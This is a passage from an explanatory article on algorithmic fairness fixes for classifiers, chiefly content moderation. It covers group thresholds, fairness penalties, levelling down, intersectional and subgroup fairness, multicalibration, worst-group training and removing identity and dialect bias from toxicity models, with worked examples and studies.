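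Lowering B's threshold catches 26 more harmful posts about B but wrongly flags another 236 acceptable ones. In the last row, harmful posts about B score 2 on average instead of 1.2, and B's misses fall without errors rising for any group.

Moving a threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, so lowering both takes new information. Moving it can still be worthwhile if the old threshold was in the wrong place. If a miss counts as much as nine false alarms, B's best threshold is 0.6, which would bring the weighted total down to 779. But both of B's error rates would then be 27.4%, and no threshold can get both below that.

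*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out the method of separate thresholds. Its equal opportunity criterion equalises one error rate, the rate at which people who deserve the good outcome are denied it, such as borrowers who would repay a loan but are refused. One threshold per group is enough to meet this criterion. The method requires knowing the group for each case, and *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) reviews it assuming this information is correct. A platform can often tell from the text which group a post is about, but it seldom knows which group the writer belongs to.

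### Equalising both error rates

Hardt and colleagues also define a stricter criterion, equalised odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. No pair of useful thresholds achieves this in the example, because at any given false positive rate the classifier catches a larger share of the harmful posts about A than of those about B. A's results must therefore get worse until they match B's.

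The method does this by making some decisions at random. If B keeps its threshold of 1, the platform could flag posts about A that score above 1.97, plus a random 14% of the rest. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 15.9% and a false negative rate of 42.1%, at a total cost of 1,043. Most of the acceptable posts about A that the platform flagged would have been chosen at random.

Hardt and colleagues estimated how the criteria would affect a lender's profit, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. The scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups than for white borrowers. The hypothetical lender profits from lending to people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. It kept 99.3% of the maximum profit with one threshold for everyone, 92.8% under equal opportunity, and 80.2% under equalised odds, which in effect limits every group to the accuracy of the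 group whose defaults are hardest to predict.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in the lender bearing this cost, because the lender can reduce it by investing in better predictions. The argument is weaker for moderation, where much of the harm from extra misses falls on the people the posts attack. Hardt and colleagues also advise developers to adjust thresholds only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

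### A penalty on the gap during training

The second fix changes the training objective. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, write one such constraint, proposed by Zafar and colleagues, in this form:

minimise L(θ) subject to −ε ≤ FNR_A − FNR_B ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the ordinary training loss and ε is the largest gap the developer will accept. The Lagrangian form of the problem turns the constraint into a penalty:

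L(θ) + k × (|FNR_A − FNR_B| − ε), with k ≥ 0.

The number k sets how heavily training penalises the gap. A training procedure can raise k while the gap is larger than ε and lower it once the gap is smaller. The constraint often makes the objective non-convex, so training may not find the best solution.

The example shows what the penalty does. With 100 harmful posts about each group, one percentage point of gap is one missed post. Let ε be zero and let each point cost k false alarms. As long as the classifier misses more harmful posts about B, the total to minimise is

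false positives + 9 × (misses in A + misses in B) + k × (misses in B − misses in A),

which equals

false positives + (9 − k) × misses in A + (9 + k) × misses in B.

The penalty therefore gives more weight to misses in B and less to misses in A. When k is 0, the best thresholds are 1 for A and 0.6 for B, and the gap is 11.6 points. The gap falls to 7.2 points when k is 1 and closes when k is about 2.7, which gives the thresholds of 1.18 and 0.38 in the table. At that point, a miss in A counts as only 6.3 false alarms, and A's miss rate has risen from 15.9% to 20.6%. The extra misses in A don't reduce misses in B, because A's threshold doesn't affect posts about B.

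The scores in this example are fixed, so the penalty can only move thresholds. In real training, it can also change the scores. If a small model cannot represent both groups well, the penalty might make it learn more about B and less about A. But Lamba and colleagues point out that, when the group is known, some methods that train a second, constrained model on top of the first only stretch or shift each group's scores. The order within each group stays the same, so the result is equivalent to separate thresholds.

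### How levelling down happens, and how often

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains why methods like these level down. A parity criterion requires two rates to be equal but does not set their level, and developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Changing the decisions the classifier is least sure about reduces accuracy least, and both groups have some of those decisions. The most accurate solution therefore improves the rate for the worse-served group and worsens it for the better-served one.

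Mittelstadt and colleagues then ran standard examples from two widely used toolkits. With Microsoft's Fairlearn, they trained decision trees to predict high incomes in the Adult dataset of US census records, enforcing three parity criteria in turn. Each time, the gap narrowed partly because results got worse for the group that had been ahead. They saw the same pattern with IBM's AI Fairness 360 on German credit data. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in recall (the share of positive cases a model finds) but lowered average recall in every group.

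These cases show that levelling down happens, but not how often. Mittelstadt and colleagues say the frequency is hard to determine because researchers usually report the gap between groups but not each group's own rate. They also leave open whether the losses in their toolkit runs were avoidable.

### Minimum rates instead of equal rates

Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, which requires every group to reach a set standard, so making one group worse off does not help to satisfy it. In the example, a platform could require the classifier to miss at most 20.6% of harmful posts about either group. A's threshold would stay at 1 and B's would drop to 0.38. B's results would be the same as when the rates are equal, A would keep its lower miss rate, and the total cost would be 788 rather than 795.

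The groups would still be 4.7 points apart. Tightening the limit to 15.9% would close the gap but bring the cost back to 807. Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same on the Adult data, where levelling up was typically less accurate than an ordinary parity constraint at the same level of equality. They showed results on the training data because the curves were noisier on the test data, so they did not establish that the minimum rates would hold for new cases.

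A minimum rate can also move errors within a group. In the example, B's false positive rate rises from 15.9% to 35.2%. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend producing more false positives for disadvantaged groups and paying for the follow-up, as a hospital might by screening some patients for cancer more often. A false positive in screening leads to another scan, but on a platform it can lead to the removal of a legitimate post unless a person checks the post first.

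A platform could instead limit both error rates. If it capped each at 25% for group B, no threshold would meet both limits, because at every threshold at least one of the rates is 27.4% or higher. The developer would then know that the classifier itself has to improve.

### Gaps that come back on new data

A developer chooses thresholds and penalties using a sample, so a gap closed on that sample may return on other data. Suppose the true miss rate is 15.9% for both groups and the test set has 100 harmful posts about each group. A gap of more than five percentage points would appear by chance nearly 30% of the time. If the developer adjusted the thresholds to remove that gap, the true miss rates would become unequal.

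In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) tested how well bias corrections carry over to new data. They ran nine experiments on datasets about topics such as income, credit and criminal justice, with three correction methods and 100 train-test splits per experiment. In four of the nine, no method achieved full fairness on the test data. Results varied widely between splits, and on many the corrected classifier was less fair than the original.

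Part of the explanation is that fairness measures depend on separate estimates for each group, and estimates for small groups are unreliable. Agrawal and colleagues proved that the variance grows as a group's share of the data shrinks, and confirmed this on synthetic data. Their fairness measures were usually about ten times as uncertain as accuracy. Applying only part of a correction gave a fairer result on new data in 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and method.

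Some failures occurred simply because the correction targeted a different fairness measure from the one being tested. In one follow-up experiment, Agrawal and colleagues corrected a classifier for equalised odds but measured whether precision was equal. Precision became less equal, which they note was to be expected given this mismatch.

### Whose decisions change

Two corrected models can have the same accuracy and the same gap between groups but change decisions for different people. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) compared several correction methods on five datasets, tuning them to similar accuracy and fairness where they could. Of the people whose decision at least one method changed, fewer than 9% had it changed by all of them. This is a strict measure, since one method that picks different people is enough to lower it.

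Retraining could also change whose decisions were altered. On the Adult data, one constrained training method changed an average of 18.9% of decisions per run, but only 0.06% of decisions changed in all ten runs. Separate thresholds changed 8.6% on average, and the same 8.5% changed in every run. The constrained method was more consistent on the COMPAS data, where it changed 31.1% of decisions on average and the same 29.7% in every run. Krco and colleagues compared each corrected model with a single original, so some of the changes probably come from retraining rather than the fix.

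The methods also differed in who gained and who lost. When Krco and colleagues equalised the shares of men and women the model classed as high earners, most methods mainly moved men out of that class. One method classed about 17% of people as high earners and another about 9%, although the two had similar accuracy and fairness scores.

*Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) shows that optimising only for group fairness and accuracy can increase this kind of arbitrariness. *Stochastic Fairness Interventions Are Arbitrary* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2025) finds that, with methods that randomise, people in different groups can face different risks of an arbitrary decision. In the equalised-odds example above, the platform flags posts at random only if they are about group A.

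### Small accuracy costs in public policy

Separate thresholds have worked well in some settings. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of cases in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. One offered mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas. The others concerned housing inspections in San Jose, school dropouts in El Salvador and teachers' funding requests on a crowdfunding site.

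Before correction, the models identified people in need at very different rates across groups. In the jail programme, for example, recall was about 50% higher for white people than for others. Rodolfa and colleagues set thresholds that equalised recall and then tested them on later data. Disparities fell substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings. Lamba and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on four policy problems. Many gave inconsistent results, but separate thresholds for each group consistently removed the disparities.

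This is strong evidence that equalising recall can leave precision almost unchanged, but the total number of selections was fixed. If a programme selects 500 people and half of them are in need, it reaches 250 people in need. If precision is the same after the fix, it still reaches 250 and misses as many as before. The thresholds have moved misses from the group with lower recall to the group with higher recall, which loses as many correct selections as the other gains. That may well be fairer. Precision probably changes little because the thresholds swap people near the cut-off, whose predicted risks are similar.

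If a moderation team can review only 500 posts a day, lowering one group's threshold shifts reviews to that group from others. Automatic blocking has no such quota, so lowering one group's threshold adds flags without removing any from other groups. The loss from equalising errors also varies with the setting. For Hardt's lender, equal opportunity reduced profit by about 6.5 points of the maximum.

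Knowing the group may not always be necessary. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness from the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) shows that leaving group membership out of a model can reduce discrimination without necessarily reducing accuracy. However, Lamba and colleagues cite earlier studies in which leaving out group membership often failed to reduce bias and sometimes increased it.

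### Removing errors with better data

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to work out whether a gap needs a trade at all. They split each group's error into three parts, using "bias" in its statistical sense:

- Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible classifier for the available information.
- Bias is the error that arises because the model's typical prediction differs from the best possible one.
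- Variance is the error that arises because the predictions depend on which examples happened to be in the training set.

The gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. In the example, the classifier might do badly on posts about B because it was trained on too few of them (variance), because the model is too simple to capture how people insult B (bias), or because the text alone does not show whether a remark is hostile (noise). More posts would help reduce variance, and a more flexible model would help reduce bias. Reducing noise requires a new kind of information, such as the conversation around the post.

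Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap in errors without new information or extra bias or variance. Adjusting thresholds after training adds bias for one group, and random decisions can be treated as adding variance. They argue that accepting this extra bias or variance makes sense only if the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure additional variables.

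In their experiments, more data often helped. On the Adult data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%, and the error rates also fell. But they projected that even with unlimited data, gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would remain. The false positive gap in the full dataset was already about 8 points, so more data of the same kind would hardly change it.

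Chen and colleagues also looked for places where the model lacked information. Among managers and executives, it missed 41.2% of high-income women and 15.7% of high-income men, and they suggested that finer job categories might help. In a separate test, a model predicted book review ratings less accurately for female authors than for male ones. They estimated that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender might eliminate the gap. None of their experiments involved moderation.

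A developer cannot tell from error rates alone why they differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical statistics for outcomes, groups and scores. In one, the score relied on a stand-in for group membership, and in the other it relied on a feature, such as income, that directly affected the outcome. The developer would need to know more about the features to choose a remedy.

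The labels may also be wrong. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments by Wick and colleagues on synthetic data, in which correcting for bias made some models more accurate on unbiased test data. The paper adds that it is still unclear which corrections work under which circumstances.

Better data can be hard to collect because a decision-maker often learns the outcome only for the cases it approves. A bank, for instance, never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, propose approving some applicants just below the threshold and using the results to correct the data. In their experiments on income and credit data, decisions became more accurate and fairer, but a bank using this method has to accept some bad loans.

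A platform has a similar gap in its labels if its reviewers see only flagged posts, because the harmful posts it misses are never labelled. It could send reviewers a sample of posts from just below the threshold, with extra posts about group B. This would take staff time but would not require removing more posts. It would help only to the extent that reviewers can recognise abuse of B better than the classifier does.

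## Effects on groups and attributes the fix did not target

Thresholds and penalties equalise error rates only between the groups a developer specifies. For example, if a developer constrains error rates by race and by sex separately, errors can rise for Black women even when both constraints are met.

### Equal by race and equal by sex

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of acceptable posts by Black writers and 2% of those by white writers. A developer retrains it to equalize false positive rates between Black and white writers and between men and women. The table shows one result that satisfies both constraints, with 1,000 acceptable posts from each of four groups.

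| Writers | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black men | 100 | 120 |
| Black women | 100 | 0 |
| White men | 20 | 0 |
| White women | 20 | 120 |
| Total | 240 | 240 |

After the fix, the false positive rate is 6% for each race and each sex. But the total number of false positives has not changed, the rate for Black men is higher than before, and the classifier flags six times as many acceptable posts by white women as it did before.

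This is possible because two constraints can't determine four rates. With groups of equal size, the constraints only require Black men to have the same rate as white women, and Black women the same rate as white men. They don't limit the difference between the two pairs' rates.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "fairness gerrymandering" for a classifier that looks fair on each attribute alone but is unfair to groups defined by a combination of attributes. In the paper's example, a classifier gives a positive label to all Black men and white women and to nobody else. Half of each race and half of each sex get a positive label, so the classifier looks fair by race alone or by sex alone.

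In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested whether fixing bias on each protected attribute separately leaves unfairness between subgroups in datasets that weren't designed to show this effect. They trained linear classifiers on four datasets about violent crime, bar exams, student grades and incomes, equalising false positive rates either on each attribute separately or across a large family of subgroups. The separate constraints left much more unfairness between subgroups on every dataset except the bar exam data, where they did almost as well as the subgroup constraints.

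Tightening the separate constraints also reduced subgroup unfairness on every dataset except the student one, though by less than the subgroup constraints did. The fix usually helped subgroups too little, and the complete reversal in the table is an extreme case. These results come from the training data, so they don't show how well either kind of constraint generalizes to new data.

### Searching for the worst subgroup

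It is hard to fix this by constraining every combination of attributes, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 59,049 possible groups, since each attribute can be yes, no or left open. A developer also cannot protect every conceivable set of people, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule on the protected attributes can describe.

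For false positives, they multiply the difference between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's acceptable posts as a share of all posts. The result must not exceed a limit, γ. If 80% of all posts in the example are acceptable, Black men's acceptable posts are 20% of the total. Their rate after the fix is 6 points above average, which gives 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012. The weighting keeps chance results in tiny groups from counting as violations, but it also permits large errors in small groups. With γ at 0.005, a group whose acceptable posts are 1% of the total could have a false positive rate 50 points above average and still be within the limit.

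Finding the worst subgroup amounts to a prediction problem. The auditor uses the writers' protected attributes to guess which acceptable posts the classifier flagged. In the gerrymandered example, guessing from race alone or sex alone is right half the time. Guessing "flagged" for Black men and "not flagged" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. Kearns and colleagues prove that, when the classifier flags half of the acceptable posts, finding a subgroup with an unequal rate is equivalent to finding a rule that predicts the flags better than chance.

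Theorists call this task weak agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can do it for every dataset in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds even when the groups are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

An auditor with five such attributes can check all 243 groups one by one, so the result matters little in that case. For larger families, Kearns and colleagues search with ordinary regression. Any gap the search finds is present in the data, but the search can miss a larger one, so in the 2018 study they also checked every one of 400 subgroups defined by two attributes of the crime data. The largest weighted gap fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 during training.

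One training method alternates between finding the worst subgroup and adjusting the classifier to reduce error and unfairness on all the subgroups found so far. On community crime data, this initially moved errors back and forth between groups. The first classifier wrongly predicted high violent crime more often for largely white communities. By round 7 it did so more often for largely Black ones, and by round 13 the pattern had reversed. The swings then shrank, and by round 1,301 the gaps had nearly disappeared. In a run with all 18 protected attributes, cutting the worst weighted gap from 0.026 to below 0.005 raised the overall error rate from 12% to 16%.

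### How often a fix for one attribute harms another

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, tested 11 correction methods on five datasets about income, reoffending, credit default and healthcare use. The protected attributes in each dataset were sex and either race or age. They used each method to correct bias on one attribute and measured the gap between groups on the other. With four kinds of model and three fairness measures, this gave 120 scenarios per method, each averaged over 20 runs.

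The worst method, Fair-SMOTE, widened the gap on the untargeted attribute in 106 of 120 scenarios (88.3%). The average across methods was 57.5%. These figures count changes of any size, and a method with no systematic effect would widen the gap about half the time by chance, so the average is weak evidence of harm. A better measure counts only increases that were both statistically significant and large compared with the variation between runs. These occurred in 29.1% of scenarios on average, but the rate varied widely by method. It was above 60% for three methods and below 5% for five others, including the equalised-odds method of Hardt and colleagues, at 3.3%.

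Reject option classification, one of the three worst methods, gives the good outcome to members of the disadvantaged group and the bad outcome to members of the advantaged group when the model is unsure. When the method targets sex, many of the uncertain cases are non-white men and white women, who each belong to one advantaged group and one disadvantaged group. Non-white men then lose good outcomes and white women gain them, which widens the racial gap. Fair-SMOTE adds synthetic examples to balance the training data on one attribute, which can make the data less balanced on another.

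Chen and colleagues also found less harm where the two attributes were more positively correlated, meaning that people advantaged on one were more often advantaged on the other. The evidence is weak because all the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.10, and two healthcare datasets with nearly identical correlations had rates of harm of about 69% and 50%.

Targeting both attributes at once often worked. Reweighting, which gives each combination of group and label its own weight in training, narrowed the largest gap between intersections in 90% of scenarios. Across all methods, targeting two attributes instead of one raised the average loss of accuracy from 2.1% to 2.4% and the loss in F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.8% to 1.7%. A developer who has data on both attributes therefore has little reason to correct only one.

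### Spillovers from editing language models

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tests corrections on language models instead of classifiers. It applies four methods to ten models with one to seven billion parameters. Two methods remove a "bias direction" from the model's internal activations, one edits its weights, and one adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes. Chand and colleagues aimed each method at gender, profession, race and religion in turn, for a total of 160 interventions, and tested the model on all four attributes after each one.

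The test, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and compares the probabilities of three continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and something unrelated. The coherence score, C, is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers at least one of the relevant continuations to the unrelated one. The stereotype score, S, is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 means no overall preference. The main score combines the two:

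C × min(S, 100 − S) / 50.

This combined score improved significantly on the targeted attribute in 20.6% of the 160 interventions. It worsened significantly on untargeted attributes in 31.5% of 480 evaluations.

But a drop in this score does not necessarily mean more stereotyping. Suppose an edit lowers a model's coherence from 90 to 80 and its stereotype score from 60 to 58. The combined score falls from 72 to 67.2, even though the model prefers stereotypes less often. Some of the reported harm is probably general damage of this kind. Interventions aimed at race lowered the profession score by 3.20 points on average, and those aimed at profession lowered it by 3.16. If the edits had mainly moved bias from the target to other attributes, the profession score should have fallen clearly less when profession was the target.

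Chand and colleagues' plot of the stereotype score alone also gives some evidence of moved bias, since many interventions reduced stereotyping on the target and increased it elsewhere. Other spillovers were beneficial. The three largest of these all came from the weight-editing method, and coherence improved in two cases but fell by more than 20% in the third. Religion had both the largest beneficial and the largest harmful spillovers, but the test has only 78 examples about religion, so one changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points.

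Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) found in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* that preference training against gender bias made three models worse at ambiguous questions about physical appearance.

### Multicalibration

One way to protect many groups at once is to require calibrated scores for all of them, including groups that overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call this multicalibration. Their algorithm starts with any set of scores and repeats one step:

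1. Choose a listed group and a score level, such as group A's posts that score about 70%.
2. Compare the average score of those posts with the share that really are harmful.
3. If the two differ by more than a tolerance α, add the difference to the score of every post in the set.

The algorithm stops when no sufficiently large set needs correcting.

Each correction lowers the total squared error. Let y be 1 for a harmful post and 0 for an acceptable one, let x be its score, and let n posts have scores that are too low by δ on average. After the correction, a post's squared error is

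(y − x − δ)² = (y − x)² − 2δ(y − x) + δ².

The values of y − x add up to nδ, so the total changes by −2nδ² + nδ² = −nδ². The total cannot fall below zero, and each correction lowers it by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end.

In the earlier example, 50 posts from group A and 50 from group B all scored 70%, but 45 of A's posts were harmful and only 25 of B's were. The algorithm raises A's scores to 90% and lowers B's to 50%. Each correction reduces the squared error by 50 × 0.2² = 2, so the total falls from 21 to 17.

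A correction can still make scores worse for part of the set. Suppose 10 of A's 50 posts are in a dialect and 7 of those are harmful, so 70% was the right score for them. Raising their scores to 90% increases their total squared error by 0.4, while the total for the other 40 posts falls by 2.4. If posts in the dialect are listed as their own group and there are enough of them, the algorithm will later bring their scores back down. Otherwise their scores will stay too high.

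Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibrating an existing model adds less than 6α to its average squared error, and show that any large change this makes to the scores improves their accuracy. The basic algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. In general, no fast algorithm avoids this, because multicalibration is as hard in the worst case as searching for unfair subgroups.

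Even so, multicalibration does not equalise error rates. If the platform's threshold is 60%, lowering B's scores from 70% to 50% means that 25 acceptable posts are no longer flagged, but 25 harmful ones get through. The earlier impossibility results still apply where base rates differ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept unequal error rates in some settings, such as testing for Tay–Sachs disease. The disease is more common among Ashkenazi Jews, so accurate predictions may produce more false positives in that population. The researchers also note that multicalibration does not correct unfair data, such as labels from annotators who misread a dialect.

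*MCGrad* (2025) describes a version of the method in large-scale commercial use that significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard recalibration technique, on 24 of 27 models in live tests. The method isn't always necessary, since *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found cases where ordinary training already gave nearly multicalibrated scores. In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), even corrections based on cheaper, less informative labels could improve models trained on full labels, across benchmarks that included CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity.

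### Worst-group training

Another approach changes the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group with a high loss has little influence. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₘ(θ),

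where θ stands for the model's parameters and Lᵢ is the average loss in group i. Their algorithm gives each group a weight, which grows faster when the group's loss is high, and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group. If the loss is convex, meaning it has no false low points, the result approaches the best possible worst-group loss on the training data. There is no such guarantee for neural networks.

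Worst-group training can also fail when a large network memorises the training data. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so no group stands out as worst, although the network does badly on new examples from some groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photos. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on new photos was 41.1% for both ordinary and worst-group training. With a strong penalty on large parameters, which prevents memorisation, it was 37.8% for ordinary training and 86.7% for worst-group training.

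These gains came with lower accuracy for other groups. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 47.8% to 88.9%, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%. The smallest group, blond men, made up about 0.85% of the training photos. If they were the group with the lowest accuracy and were equally rare in the test set, then for every 10,000 photos the network made about 35 fewer errors on blond men and 235 more on everyone else. This can happen because another group's loss doesn't affect the objective until it reaches the level of the worst group's.

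Giving rare groups a fixed extra weight can reduce accuracy on the group where the model does worst. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, this accuracy fell from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because training overemphasised the rarest group. Worst-group training, which focuses on the group where the model does worst, raised it to 77.7%.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that if one group's labels are much noisier than the others', the model either overfits the noise or ends up with unequal losses. Posts containing reclaimed slurs might be such a group, since annotators rarely agree on how to label them. Training could then keep giving these posts more weight, and other posts less, without the model learning anything useful.

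### Which groups these methods can protect

Both methods need either a list of groups or a class of functions that can describe them. Worst-group training requires a group label for every training example, but the finished model does not use the labels. Multicalibration also requires knowing group membership when scoring new posts, so for groups of writers it has the same problem as separate thresholds.

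The groups in multicalibration don't have to be demographic. A platform could define them by rules about the text, such as "contains a word typical of this dialect" or "mentions a religion", and let the algorithm search for combinations with inaccurate scores. This would protect writers only to the extent that the rules identify them. Sagawa and colleagues report that worst-group training can also work when the groups are imperfectly specified. But neither method can target a group that is missing from the records and can't be identified from the text, such as writers with an undisclosed disability. An audit using the same data could not detect errors that a fix had moved to that group.

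## Removing identity and dialect cues from moderation classifiers

Early toxicity classifiers treated African American English (AAE) and words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of abuse. Researchers have worked on removing these cues since at least 2017, and this is the most studied repair of a safety classifier. Most of the papers report what happened to false positives. They report less consistently whether the classifier then missed more abuse of the same groups, whether it still treated dialects unequally, and whether errors changed for anyone else.

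### How the cues entered the models

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments were toxic, so these figures imply that more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier that flagged every comment with the word would usually have been right on this data, but it would also have flagged harmless comments such as "I am a gay man".

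With dialect, the labels themselves were biased, whereas with identity words the problem was mainly which comments the dataset contained. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) used software to estimate whether tweets were in African American English (AAE) or white-aligned English, based on words typical of areas with many Black or white residents. A classifier trained on one widely used dataset labelled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of white-aligned ones. But it let through 7.9% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled offensive or hateful, against 1.1% of such AAE tweets.

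Sap and colleagues then asked new annotators to rate 1,351 tweets. The annotators rated AAE tweets as potentially offensive to someone 42.5% of the time when they had no information about dialect, 33.1% when they knew the dialect, and 30.1% when they were asked to consider the writer's likely race. Some of the original labels therefore probably came from unfamiliarity with the dialect, although some annotators may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

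A repair that targets a list of words could leave much of a classifier's dialect bias in place. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) compared classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets, and all of them flagged tweets in African American English more often than tweets in standard American English. Comparing only tweets that contained the same keyword usually narrowed the gap but did not close it.

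### Adding acceptable examples

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the over-represented identity words harmlessly. For each word, they added enough to bring its share of toxic examples down to the average for the dataset. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. They also trained a control model with 4,620 random passages.

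The test used 77,000 sentences built from templates, half of them toxic, with different identity words in the same slot. Dixon and colleagues added up how far each word's error rate was from the overall rate. These totals fell by 29% for false positives and 16% for false negatives, but neither fell in the control model. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

This is the best evidence in this literature of a fix that removed errors. The fix resembles the remedy that Chen, Johansson and Sontag recommend for gaps caused by too little data, because the new examples gave the classifier information it lacked. But the toxic templates were blunt ("I hate all…"), so the test is weak evidence about subtler abuse. Dixon and colleagues did not measure errors by dialect.

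### Forcing equal scores when an identity word changes

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tried to make a classifier give the same score to a comment whichever identity it mentioned. One method, blindness, replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder. Another, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty to the training loss:

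J(x) + λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|.

Here J is the ordinary loss, x is a comment, x′ is the same comment with a different identity word, and g is the classifier's log-odds for "toxic". The original classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 98% and "Some people are straight" at 2%. The log-odds are 3.9 and −3.9, so the penalty for the mismatch is 7.8 × λ. With λ at 5, the penalty is 39, about ten times the ordinary loss of 3.9 for wrongly scoring the first sentence at 98%.

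The penalty is zero when the two scores are equal, even if both are wrong. The next table shows how much this matters.

| Sentence | Original | Blindness | Pairing, λ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some people are gay | 98% | 61% | 14% |
| Some people are straight | 2% | 61% | 14% |
| Some people are Jewish | 28% | 61% | 13% |
| Some people are Muslim | 46% | 61% | 14% |

At a 50% threshold, the original classifier wrongly flags one of these sentences. Blindness makes the scores equal and flags all four, while pairing flags none.

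Pairing looks much worse on toxic comments. Among test comments that mentioned an identity, the model with λ at 5 missed 83 toxic ones that the original caught, and caught only 20 that the original missed. On a separate set of forum comments, the share of acceptable comments passed differed between identity words by an average of 8.4 percentage points without pairing and 4.1 with it. The average gap in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 8.2 to 11.2 points. The penalty acted much like a higher threshold for flagging comments that mention an identity.

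With a weaker penalty (λ = 0.05), both gaps fell slightly, to 5.8 and 7.8 points, and swapping an identity word in an acceptable comment changed the score half as much as before. Garg and colleagues also tested identity words left out of training. For these, the average change in score was 9.1 points in the original model, 9.0 with blindness and 7.6 with the strongest pairing, so groups missing from the list gained little. The study did not test dialect.

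### When the swap changes the meaning

One author judged that 27 of the 83 newly missed comments were toxic because of the particular identity they mentioned. Garg and colleagues call such cases asymmetric counterfactuals and give the example of "That's so gay", which people use as an insult, and "That's so straight", which they don't.

If one sentence in a pair is harmful and the other is acceptable, a classifier that gives them equal scores must get exactly one wrong, because it will flag both or pass both at any threshold. Passing both leaves the insult up, so the equal treatment harms the people the insult targets. But this explains only about a third of the newly missed comments, and Garg and colleagues do not account for the other 56.

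Garg and colleagues tried applying the penalty only to acceptable comments, where swapping identity words is less likely to change the right answer. The penalty still affected toxic comments. Even with λ at 1, a swap changed their scores by an average of 2.9 points, down from 24.1. Training had made the classifier's internal representations of the identity words nearly identical, and the classifier used those representations for every comment.

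Another option is to ask people which swaps preserve the meaning. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) generated pairs by swapping words and by having language models rewrite sentences. Crowdworkers then judged whether the two versions deserved the same treatment. They said yes for more than 75% of the pairs, but equal scores might be a mistake for the rest. Dorner and colleagues trained a second model to predict these judgements and applied Garg's penalty only to pairs it classified as deserving the same treatment.

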